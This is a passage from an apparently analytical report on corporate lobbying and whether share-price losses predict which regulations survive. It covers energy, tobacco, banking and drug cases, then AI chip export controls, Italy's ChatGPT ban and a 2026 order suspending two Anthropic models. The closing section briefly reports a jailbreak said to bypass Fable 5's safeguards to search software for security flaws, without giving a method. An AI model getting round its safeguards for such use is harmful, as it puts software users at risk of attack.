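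| Group | Firms' sales ($ billion) | Lobbying, 2007–08 ($ million) | Lobbying per $1,000 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 71.7 | 139.6 | $1.95 |
| Oil and gas | 1,443.7 | 160.6 | $0.11 |
| Nuclear | 87.8 | 70.7 | $0.80 |
| Renewable | 14.7 | 30.4 | $2.07 |

Relative to sales, coal and renewable energy firms spent the most on lobbying. Coal had the most to fear from limits on carbon, and renewable energy firms relied on tax credits that Congress had to keep renewing. The coal group, which includes utilities that burn coal, spent almost as much as the oil and gas group with only a twentieth of the sales. This comparison exaggerates the gap with oil, because the big oil companies make many of their sales outside the United States.

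Leippold and colleagues studied lobbying on climate policy by listed American firms from 2001 to 2022. Firms don't have to report which side they are on, so the researchers inferred it from political donations. They counted a firm's climate lobbying as opposition to climate policy if more than three quarters of its executives' donations went to Republicans, and as support if that share went to Democrats. When the executives' donations didn't settle it, they used those of the firm's lobbyists.

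Firms that lobbied on climate spent an average of $277,000 a year against climate policy and $185,000 a year for it. The oil and gas industry and the utility industry spent the most against it, about $232 million each over the whole period. Among individual firms, the utility Southern Company spent the most against it, $88 million, and PG&E, another utility, spent the most for it, $54 million. Firms with higher carbon emissions spent more against climate policy relative to their assets. So did power companies that relied on coal and gas, while those with nuclear plants spent more in favor. Surprisingly, companies that relied on renewable energy did not spend more in favor.

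Share prices suggest that firms tended to spend against climate bills they would lose from and in favor of those they would gain from. When Senator Lindsey Graham dropped his support for the climate bill in April 2010, the shares of firms that had spent more against climate policy did better than others, and the shares of firms that had spent in favor fell. The pattern reversed when Senator Joe Manchin's deal on the Inflation Reduction Act became public in July 2022, though that deal also covered drug prices and corporate taxes, so climate policy may not explain all of the reaction. These results do not show that a firm with twice as much to lose spent twice as much.

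Meng and Rode estimate from share prices that Chevron was among the winners from Waxman-Markey, but it is the third-largest opponent of climate policy in Leippold and colleagues' data. Opposition seems more plausible for an oil company.

### Whether concentration makes a difference

Olson's argument implies that an industry with a few dominant firms should spend more on politics than one with thousands of small firms. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, tested this with nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017. They found no significant link between an industry's concentration and the share of its revenue spent on lobbying. Bigger firms spent more dollars but a smaller share of their revenue, and lobbying grew with revenue in the same way for a sector's leading firms as for the rest.

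Other researchers have found a link between concentration and lobbying. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2022) found that lobbying and campaign contributions rose after mergers as industries became more concentrated. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, reports the same for internet companies, drug makers and oil companies. Studying mergers isolates the effect of concentration better than comparing sectors as different as construction and finance. But merging firms may also lobby more to get the merger approved or because they expect closer scrutiny afterward.

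These researchers measured the largest firms' share of the market or of its revenue, but Olson's argument is about the concentration of losses. The two can be very different. For example, the proposal to suspend COVID-19 vaccine patents threatened Moderna far more than Pfizer, although Pfizer is a much larger company. So it remains unknown whether industries with concentrated losses lobby more per dollar at stake.

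Concentration does seem to affect how firms lobby. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) found that, in lobbying on trade policy, firms in concentrated industries mostly lobbied separately, while firms in competitive ones relied more on trade associations. They explain that if customers see little difference between two American firms' products, a tariff that protects only one firm's product lets that firm raise its price, but its customers then switch to the other firm. Both firms do better with a tariff on the whole industry, so they have a reason to lobby together. A firm with a distinctive product can benefit from a tariff of its own.

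Small firms therefore often leave lobbying to associations rather than not lobbying at all. Kerr and colleagues note that 96 percent of the US Chamber of Commerce's members have 100 employees or fewer. The Chamber spent $267 million against climate policy between 2001 and 2022, more than all the other associations that Leippold and colleagues examined combined. Leippold and colleagues divide the associations' spending among their members by revenue and estimate that firms' indirect spending against climate policy was about a third of their direct spending. That is far more than the 5 percent that associations and advocacy groups contributed to lobbying on Waxman-Markey.

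### Why firms spend so little

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out that political donations are tiny compared with the value of the policies they supposedly buy. If a few million dollars could secure billions in subsidies, other firms should offer more until donating was no longer a bargain. They concluded that people donate mostly to take part in politics, much as they volunteer, and that donations buy little policy.

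Kerr and colleagues report, however, that spending on lobbying is about nine times as large as spending on donations. Even so, lobbying spending is small relative to the stakes. In McCarty and Shahshahani's data, the average sector spends about 0.02 percent of its revenue on lobbying, or $200,000 for every $1 billion.

One answer to the puzzle is that lobbying rarely changes much. Kang tracked 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, following each one as it moved between bills. Only 45 became law, and 387 never got out of committee. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because firms on opposite sides canceled out about a fifth of each other's efforts.

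Lobbying can still pay well, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to an interest group. Kang estimates that a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points if nobody else lobbied. For a policy worth $500 million, that change is worth $6 million. The average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so the high average return doesn't mean that firms should have spent much more.

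This doesn't fully explain lobbying on the climate bill. Meng and Rode estimate the effect of that lobbying at 13 points, which was worth far more to shareholders than firms spent to get it. Olson's free-rider problem may explain some of the gap between what firms spent and what their shareholders gained.

The gap between 0.05 and 13 points is also less surprising given the differences in spending and in the chance of passage. The energy sector spent a total of $608 million on lobbying in 2007 and 2008, or about $1.1 million for each policy in Kang's study. Waxman-Markey attracted hundreds of times as much. It had also passed the House and had a real chance of becoming law, and lobbying has more room to change an outcome that is in doubt.

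Firms may also not need to spend much on lobbying if nobody opposes them. McCarty and Shahshahani found that agriculture accounts for just 0.3 percent of federal lobbying, even though farmers have a reputation for political strength, and that only one or two organizations lobby on most bills. In an article on the energy research, Kang (2015) adds that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda altogether, in which case those policies would not appear in the data.

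### What the records miss

Federal law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. Many lawyers and executives who influence policy fall outside that definition, as the meetings at the Federal Reserve showed. Firms also don't have to report what they spend on advertising or on organizing letters from the public. The Sling, which covers competition policy, makes this objection to McCarty and Shahshahani's study, arguing that much corporate influence doesn't appear in the disclosures.

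Firms report one spending total on each lobbying form, so researchers have to divide it among the issues listed. Leippold and colleagues divide it equally. By that method, FedEx spent $5.3 million of its $18.7 million in reported lobbying on climate policy in 2009, far less per year than Meng and Rode's figure for the company implies. An equal split may be wrong too, since a firm could list ten issues and care about only one.

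Lobbying reports have also become less informative. Before 2010, more than 80 percent of the reports that Leippold and colleagues classified as climate lobbying used climate terms. By the end of 2022, fewer than 35 percent did, because firms increasingly gave only a bill's number or title. A researcher who searched for words like "carbon tax" would miss most of the recent climate lobbying spending and might conclude that firms had lost interest.

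Leippold and colleagues note that only 19 of the 50 states publish usable lobbying figures, and that federal lobbying has been about 70 percent of the known total since 2015. The missing state figures matter most for restrictions that states impose.

### How well expected losses predict spending

A firm's expected loss predicts what it will lobby about better than how much it will spend on lobbying overall. During the financial crisis and the debate over Dodd-Frank, lobbying on banking and finance jumped, but the financial industry's share of all lobbying fell in 2008 and 2009 and rose only slightly in 2010. McCarty and Shahshahani found the same pattern when Congress debated the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The affected industries mostly moved their lobbyists from other issues instead of hiring more. Microsoft's lobbying spending peaked in 2013, not in the early 2000s,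 when the government's antitrust case threatened the company. That example is weaker evidence, because lobbyists are less useful against a lawsuit than against a bill.

A firm's size also only weakly predicts how much it spends on lobbying. In Kerr and colleagues' data, the correlation between sales and lobbying among firms that lobby is 0.28, so differences in sales account for only about 8 percent of the variation in spending. Apple has often had the highest revenue of the big technology companies since 2010, but through 2017 it spent less on lobbying than all of them except Twitter.

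To predict who will resist a new restriction, it is therefore better to start with the firms that already have lobbyists and then ask which of them would lose the most. Firms that would lose heavily but have never lobbied will probably either not lobby at first or rely on a trade association.

Even firms with lobbyists and a lot to lose may lobby less if they expect to fail. Opponents of climate policy spent about $31 million a quarter at the height of the fight over Waxman-Markey. In 2022, as Congress moved toward passing the Inflation Reduction Act, they spent less than $18 million a quarter, while supporters spent more than $42 million. Leippold and colleagues suggest that the opponents may have seen less to gain from spending more.

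## Whether the size and concentration of losses predicted which restrictions lasted

Governments were somewhat more likely to block, delay or dilute restrictions that had caused large falls in share prices, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The concentration of losses does not seem to have predicted which restrictions lasted.

The table lists the cases from energy, tobacco, banking and drugs. Losses are share-price reactions unless marked otherwise. The last column gives the years from the announcement (for the climate bill, from the House vote) to the restriction's defeat, or to December 2026 if it is in force or still pending. For most of these cases nobody has calculated how concentrated the losses were, so the concentration column is a rough judgment.

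| Restriction | Loss to shareholders | Concentration | Lobbying | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US climate bill | About 1% if certain ($150 billion) | Low | Over $700 million, both sides | Blocked | 1 |
| German levy on old coal plants | No clear fall; 18% of RWE's profits by calculation | Very high: RWE | Companies and unions against | Blocked, paid closures instead | Under 1 |
| German nuclear exit | About 6% in a week | Very high: four firms | Mostly lawsuits | Kept | 15 |
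| EU carbon market | A gain for many firms | Low | No figures | Kept | 21 |
| Broadcast cigarette ad ban | Probably a gain | Very high: six firms | Industry asked for an early start | Kept | 55 |
| 1998 tobacco settlement | Near zero over two days | Very high: four firms | Industry signed it | Kept | 28 |
| Nicotine cap | Altria 9.5% in a day | High | Industry against | Delayed | 9 |
| Menthol ban | British American Tobacco about 10% in a day | High | Mass letter campaigns against | Blocked | 6 |
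| Volcker rule | 2% over two days, not significant | High: trading banks | 30 listed firms commented | Diluted | 16 |
| Debit-card fee cap | Payment companies 7% | Medium | Banks against, retailers for | Diluted | 16 |
| Capital surcharge | Small, faded in three days | Very high: giant banks | No figures | Kept | 12 |
| 2023 capital increase | No clear measure | High: large banks | Television ads, threat of a lawsuit | Blocked | 3 |
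| Clinton health plan | About 38% over 21 months | Low: several industries | Drug makers, insurers, small firms | Blocked | 1 |
| Vaccine patent waiver | Moderna 6% in a day | Very high: Moderna | Drug makers against | Diluted | 6 |
| Medicare price negotiation | Perhaps 2% to 6% by calculation | Medium | Drug makers, mostly alone | Diluted, then kept | 4 |

### Which cases fit

Six restrictions caused large losses, defined here as a share price fall of 5 percent or more for the hardest-hit firms. Governments blocked, delayed or diluted five of the six, all except Germany's nuclear exit. Another eight caused a small fall, no clear fall or a gain, and governments blocked or diluted four of those. If the size of the loss were unrelated to the outcome, a gap at least this wide in the predicted direction would still occur about 24 percent of the time.

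The 24 percent figure changes a lot if a single case is reclassified. The debit-card cap has been in force for 15 years, and counting it as kept raises the figure to 47 percent. The Volcker announcement lowered bank shares by 7 percent before any adjustment for the market's fall, to which the banks probably contributed. Counting that as a large loss lowers the figure from 24 percent to 13 percent.

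The prediction is most accurate where established firms gained value or lost none. The advertising ban, the tobacco settlement and the EU carbon market have all lasted more than 20 years. It is least accurate for the coal levy, which barely moved share prices but was gone within four months, and for the climate bill, whose expected cost was very large in dollars but only about 1 percent of the firms' value.

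Twelve of the restrictions imposed losses that were visible in share prices or likely on other evidence. In eight of them the losses fell mainly on a few firms, and two of the eight survived intact. None of the four with more widely spread losses did. The two with the broadest losses, the climate bill and the Clinton plan, died in the Senate, where opponents from many industries could each lobby different senators. Olson's argument is about whether an industry will organize at all. In most of these fights the industries had lobbyists and trade associations from the start, so concentration explains less of the outcome.

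These fifteen cases are not a random sample. Economists run event studies on rules that made headlines, most of which were contested. The sample therefore leaves out minor rules that firms quietly accepted and proposals that officials dropped before announcing them. The measurements also differ, and a one-day fall for one company is not comparable with a 21-month fall for twelve.

### Why the same fall can mean opposite things

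A more basic problem would remain even with a thousand cases. Share prices already include investors' forecast of how the political fight will end. For a single announcement,

observed loss ≈ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *k* × *F*

where *F* is what the firm would lose if the rule took effect exactly as written, *k* is the share of that loss that investors expect to survive lobbying and rewriting, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the rule's chances before and after the news. Dividing by the change in probability, as researchers do to find the implied full loss, gives *k* × *F*. It doesn't give *F*.

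Take two firms, each worth $100 billion without any threat of regulation:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if adopted as written | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Share of the loss that investors expect to survive | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of adoption, before and after the news | 10%, then 90% | 10%, then 30% |
| Fall on the announcement | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Further fall if adopted as written | $0.5 billion | $34 billion |
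| Value of cutting the chance by one point | $50 million | $200 million |

An event study finds the same $4 billion loss for both rules. Rule A is mild and nearly certain to take effect, so the company it targets has little reason to fight. Rule B would be disastrous for its target, but investors expect it to fail or be weakened. Rule B's target would gain four times as much as Rule A's from each percentage point cut from the rule's chance of taking effect, and weakening Rule B by another tenth of its original severity would be worth $1.2 billion.

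Investors' forecasts can even reverse the prediction, so that larger share-price falls go with rules that last. Suppose twenty rules would each cost firms 20 percent of their value. When the government announces them, ten go from no chance of taking effect to an 80 percent chance, so shares fall 16 percent. The other ten reach only a 10 percent chance, and shares fall 2 percent. If investors judge the odds correctly, about eight of the first ten rules and one of the second ten will take effect. Larger falls then predict survival, although every rule is equally harsh. In the cases above, larger falls go slightly more with failure, so the true link between a rule's severity and its failure may be stronger than those cases suggest.

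One way to partly distinguish rules like A from rules like B is to check how share prices react when a government weakens the rule. If investors had fully expected the weakening, prices would not move. Payment companies' shares regained most of their loss when the Federal Reserve loosened its cap on debit-card fees, so investors had not expected most of the change.

Another way to estimate the full loss is to use something other than share prices, such as the profits at risk. By that measure, investors priced in about 40 percent of the worst case for the menthol ban, about 12 percent for the nicotine cap and almost none for the coal levy. The full loss is the better guide to how hard a firm will fight, and the fraction priced in is the better guide to whether investors expect the firm to win. Only the climate bill had a betting market that gave the probability of passage, and even there the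 $150 billion is the cost of whatever version investors thought might pass.

### What a random sample of lobbying fights shows

The best remedy for hand-picked cases is a random sample, and Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide the largest one for lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some famous and some very obscure, and they followed each for about four years.

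After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. When policy did change, it usually changed significantly (27 issues) rather than modestly (13 issues).

Money predicted the winners poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. According to the book's synopsis, resources explain under 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often had allies with little money, and a strong push from one side usually brought out strong opponents. Groups also based how much they committed on their chances and their rivals, so spending partly reflects the expected result, as share prices do.

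Only 19 issues had a lopsided balance of resources. Defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they had the large advantage, and challengers got some change on five of the twelve where they had it. In a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, defenders with a strong resource position had a 94 percent chance of keeping the policy unchanged for two years, compared with 76 percent for those with a weak one. That 18-point difference is of the same order of magnitude as the 13 points that Meng and Rode attribute to lobbying on the climate bill. The effect was weaker after four years.

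The president mattered much more. Defenders had an 88 percent chance of keeping existing policy for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. Drug companies, for example, had more resources than the groups that wanted cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, and Congress dropped the provision those groups supported. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. The administration was pushing for change on only twelve of the issues, though, so the 29 percent is imprecise.

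*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the same 98 issues and found that business did worse than citizen groups when it faced opposition, but much better than they did when neither faced any. Unopposed issues were rare. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending can cancel out while a small top tier of groups still tends to get its way. The 98-issue sample also undercounts disputes that take place only within agencies or courts, where banks won many of their concessions.

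Existing policy is hard to change, so firms have a better chance of stopping a restriction before it takes effect than of reversing it afterward. Nine of the fifteen restrictions took effect in some form, and all nine still stand. This is partly a matter of definition, since a blocked rule never takes effect. Some restrictions have been reversed after taking effect, including Australia's carbon charge and the strict supervision of mid-sized American banks.

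### Reforms that create their own defenders

Existing policy is easier to undo when the groups it hurt still have lobbyists and its beneficiaries have stopped paying attention. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied reforms that served the general public at the expense of organized interests. Kelman (2008), a former head of federal procurement policy, reports in *How to sustain reforms*, a review of Patashnik's book, that most of the reforms eroded after they passed. Often the reforms stayed in law while later policies undid their purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering.

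The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform, according to Kamarck in *Reinventing Reform*. Congress also cut farm subsidies in 1996 but had restored them by 2002. In 1988 it expanded Medicare's coverage and charged better-off retirees for it. It repealed the law about a year later, after those retirees revolted.

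*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) argues that reforms last when they destroy the old arrangement and change the politics around it. Airline deregulation is one reform that lasted. The 1978 law closed the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Some of the airlines that had benefited most from that protection went bankrupt, and the reform allowed new airlines to form. The trading system for acid rain permits also survived long after the politicians who passed it had left office.

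This helps explain what happened to several restrictions in the table. Retailers defend the debit-card cap because they earn billions from it, and the states defend the tobacco settlement because it pays them every year. The menthol ban would have prevented many deaths, but the people it saved would never have known it had saved them, and no large company stood to gain.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), add that slow benefits and narrow votes make a law fragile. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942, and Congress moved the date forward to 1940 partly to save the program. They also cite research that found laws were more likely to be amended later if they faced more opposition at passage. Medicare price negotiation doesn't fit this well, since it passed without any Republican votes and a Republican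 Congress kept it. Outright reversal is uncommon, and laws are more likely to be weakened. Patashnik and Zelizer report that federal spending programs have about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of their first ten years, or roughly 10 percent over the decade.

Firms may defend a rule they once fought if they have already paid to comply with it. Patashnik and Zelizer doubted that Dodd-Frank had reached that point by 2013. Some 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on it in the first quarter of 2011, and regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 deadlines that had passed by September 2013. In his later book *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach, so he treats losses as one cause of resistance but not the only one.

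### When the public is watching

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who studied corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, offers the simplest rival theory. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010) argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence organized managers have over its rules. Officials defer to business expertise on technical questions that voters ignore, but once voters are watching, politicians have a reason to listen to them instead.

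The bank rules follow this pattern closely. Congress passed Dodd-Frank while voters were angry about the bailouts, and the banks won concessions later, in comment letters and private meetings. The nuclear exit also fits. But voters were also watching the Clinton plan, the climate bill and the menthol ban, and all three failed. Support for the Clinton plan fell sharply while the public was following it. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed. This doesn't contradict Culpepper, whose argument is about whether business gets its way, but it does mean that public attention alone isn't enough to make a restriction last.

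Business can also win in public. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, reassessed his theory after a decade of populism. Swiss voters went against a united business community on executive pay and immigration. But when business associations said a proposed inheritance tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, they helped to turn voters against it. He also found companies more divided than before. Once it was clear that the British government would force large banks to restructure, their common front collapsed as each bank fought for its own interests. A restriction that affects a few firms in different ways may therefore meet separate campaigns, each seeking its own exemption.

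### Other predictors to check

Five other features of a restriction seem at least as useful as the share-price loss:

- Public attention, including which side the public takes. Heavy news coverage of a rule that voters have come to distrust helps its opponents.
- Compensation. What matters is how much the government offers, and whether it does so before or after the restriction passes.
- Legal form. A new administration can withdraw an agency's proposal, which is how the menthol ban ended. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The tobacco settlement is a contract that neither side can drop alone.
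- Time before the rule takes effect. Germany's parliament voted on the nuclear exit within four months of the first announcement, while the nicotine cap has been pending through two changes of administration.
- Gains to some firms. Established businesses stood to gain from six of the fifteen restrictions, and five of the six are in force, against four of the other nine. The odds of a gap at least that wide by luck are about 17 percent. With five unrelated predictors to choose from, the odds that at least one would look that good are about 60 percent, so this one needs testing on cases that didn't suggest it.

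## Restrictions already imposed on AI

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for almost three weeks. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. None of these restrictions aimed to slow AI everywhere, but they are the closest thing to a test of whether the pattern from past regulation holds for AI.

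### What export controls cost American suppliers

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms can't freely sell to. Selling to a company on the strictest of these, the Entity List, requires a license, which the department usually refuses. The department added the telecoms company Huawei to the list in 2019 for violating sanctions on Iran, and the chip maker SMIC in 2020 for its ties to the Chinese military.

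Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what these listings cost the listed firms' American suppliers in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They matched the lists to a database of supplier relationships and identified 250 events between 2010 and 2022 involving 156 American suppliers. They measured cumulative abnormal returns from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it, using models that account for the market's movement and factors such as company size.

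The suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent on average, mostly in the first few days. They had not fallen significantly in the ten days before, so the listings seem to have surprised investors more than most of the bills and rules in earlier sections did. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion.

The 2.5 percent figure is more reliable than the $130 billion total. An average loss of $857 million at 2.5 percent implies an average market value of about $34 billion, so very large companies account for much of the total. If those companies fell by less than the average because no single Chinese customer matters much to them, $130 billion is too high. The total could also be too low, because it counts each supplier once and some went through several listings. The events also overlap, since many suppliers sold to the same few Chinese companies.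 Huawei's listing came days after the United States had raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and a general model of share returns can't fully separate the effects of the two.

But the suppliers' accounts support the finding. Their revenue fell 8.6 percent and their workforce 6.6 percent relative to exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' operating profit dropped by a quarter of its average level. Banks cut their term loans and charged them more.

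Some of this damage arose because suppliers did more than the law required. They dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or end up on a list themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace them with customers at home or in allied countries. The Chinese companies on a list adjusted more easily. They signed up new Chinese suppliers, and the foreign firms that already sold to them earned more revenue.

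The losses were spread over many firms, most of which had other customers. Some firms looked for legal ways to keep selling instead of fighting the listings. In May 2019, for example, the memory maker Micron stopped shipping to Huawei, which is still on the list. Micron resumed some shipments within weeks, after deciding that the rules allowed them.

### Nvidia and the chip rules

In October 2022 the US government extended its restrictions from named companies to anyone in China, covering sales of a whole class of chips. This limited compute, though only in one country, and it hurt Nvidia far more than other companies because Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models.

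Nvidia could shrink its loss by redesigning its products. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia legally sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government closed this loophole by dropping the data-speed limit, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less computing power but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 the government also restricted sales of advanced memory chips.

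The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025, a week before leaving office, would have gone much further. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while about 120 other countries, including India, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, would have faced caps. The rule also covered the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced proprietary models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

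On April 15, 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the U.S. government would require a license to sell its H20 chip in China. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

The table gives Nvidia's share reaction to each restriction. The last column assumes that its shares normally move twice as much as the market.

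| News | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for its best chips, September 1, 2022 | −7.7% | +0.3% | −8.3% |
| Rule extended to redesigned chips, October 17, 2023 | −4.7% | 0.0% | −4.7% |
| Diffusion Rule, January 13, 2025 | −2.0% | +0.2% | −2.4% |
| License for the H20, April 16, 2025 | −6.9% | −2.2% | −2.5% |

The two restrictions with the larger abnormal falls in Nvidia's shares lasted for years, while the other two ended within four months. Olson's argument predicts the opposite, but the pattern is consistent with investors selling less when they expect a restriction to be reversed. Four events in one company's shares are too few to show which explanation is right, especially as Nvidia's shares often move 3 percent in a day for no obvious reason.

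Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter because of the H20 limit. If half of that was profit and the loss recurred every quarter, the lost profits were worth about $160 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or 6 percent of the company's value. The stock's raw fall of 6.9 percent was slightly more than that, but its abnormal return of −2.5 percent was less than half of it. Whether the reaction matched the lost profits therefore depends heavily on how much of that day's market decline had nothing to do with Nvidia. Investors were also reacting to a warning about tariffs from the Federal Reserve's chairman.

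### The reversals and their terms

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. The next day its shares rose 4 percent, adding about $160 billion to its value, while the market fell. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

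The Chinese government then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. The investors who bid up the shares in July had correctly forecast American policy but not China's response.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which matches the computing power of the best chips banned in 2022 and has more memory, if the U.S. government received a 25 percent cut. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would consider each license separately, an outside laboratory in the United States would test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Nvidia still could not sell China its newest chips. Chinese officials again held up purchases. In late February Nvidia said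 it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China, and it assumed no sales to Chinese data centers in its forecast for the next quarter.

The US government has now partly reversed its 2022 chip controls, which it had tightened for three years. It charges for sales of some chips it used to ban, so it now earns money when Nvidia sells more.

### Why the government changed course

If the H20 limit put $160 billion at risk for Nvidia, cutting the chance of a permanent limit by one percentage point was worth $1.6 billion. Yet Nvidia reported spending only about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much of the lobbying himself, which doesn't appear in lobbying reports. He attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, but the government restricted the H20 within days. He met the president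 again in July, shortly before the government reversed the restriction.

Huang had much the same access both times, so access can't fully explain why the second attempt worked. The trade dispute with China changed more between April and July. In April China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American car makers and arms manufacturers need, and the two governments negotiated over the following months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. In November 2025 the American government also agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, as part of a truce in which China suspended new export limits of its own. Trade bargaining therefore seems the best explanation for the timing of the reversal, though Huang probably helped make the president willing to trade the H20.

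The Diffusion Rule mainly affected countries other than China, so trade with China doesn't explain its end. It had few defenders once Biden left office. Nvidia attacked it on the day it came out, and governments that faced caps objected to their second-class status. The Trump administration was also courting Gulf states that wanted to buy huge numbers of chips. Anthropic supported the rule, asked for some of its limits to be tighter, and argued about it with Nvidia in public. An American AI developer loses nothing directly when foreign rivals can't buy chips, and may gain, while a chip maker loses customers.

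Officials also argued for selling on strategic grounds, saying that controls push China to develop its own chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes the same argument, citing the New York Fed's results and another study, which found that controls on technology with military uses led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations between 2007 and 2019. This evidence applies better to the older controls than to the chip rules. Under the older controls, a Chinese company that lost one American supplier could often buy from someone else, but the 2022 rule also covers chipmaking machines and foreign chips made with American technology. When the US government allowed sales again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy. They apparently wanted a domestic chip industry whether or not American chips were available.

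### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT was breaking privacy law and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which wasn't publicly traded, blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The ban also affected publicly traded companies whose employees used it.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed ones. They compared Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, according to a summary of the same title by the research center of Mirova, an investment firm. They also found that smaller firms lost more. Bertomeu suggested in Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that generative AI helps small firms in particular because it is cheap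 and easy to adopt.

A 9 percent fall is far too large for a month without a chatbot. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit earns about 0.6 percent of its value in a month, so losing all of that profit would justify only a 0.6 percent fall. Investors may have expected the ban to last for years or to spread to other AI tools. If so, the exposed firms should have made up most of the loss once the ban ended. Alternatively, something else may have hurt these firms. Measures of exposure to AI usually rank banks and other financial companies high, and investors were still nervous about banks after the failures of March 2023. Comparing Italian firms with other European ones reduces this problem only to the extent that the bank scare hit Italy and its neighbors equally.

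There is better evidence that the ban changed how people worked. In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to study financial analysts. During the ban, Italian analysts used AI less, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

The ban ended on April 28 because OpenAI met the regulator's main conditions. The company published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use even if they had never used ChatGPT, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Some politicians, including Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, criticized the ban, but the regulator's specific list of demands gave OpenAI a quicker way to end it than lobbying.

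### Anthropic's models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, called the order unprecedented.

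The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, that let users search software for security flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The warning reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) also traces the order to a phone call from Jassy. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown.

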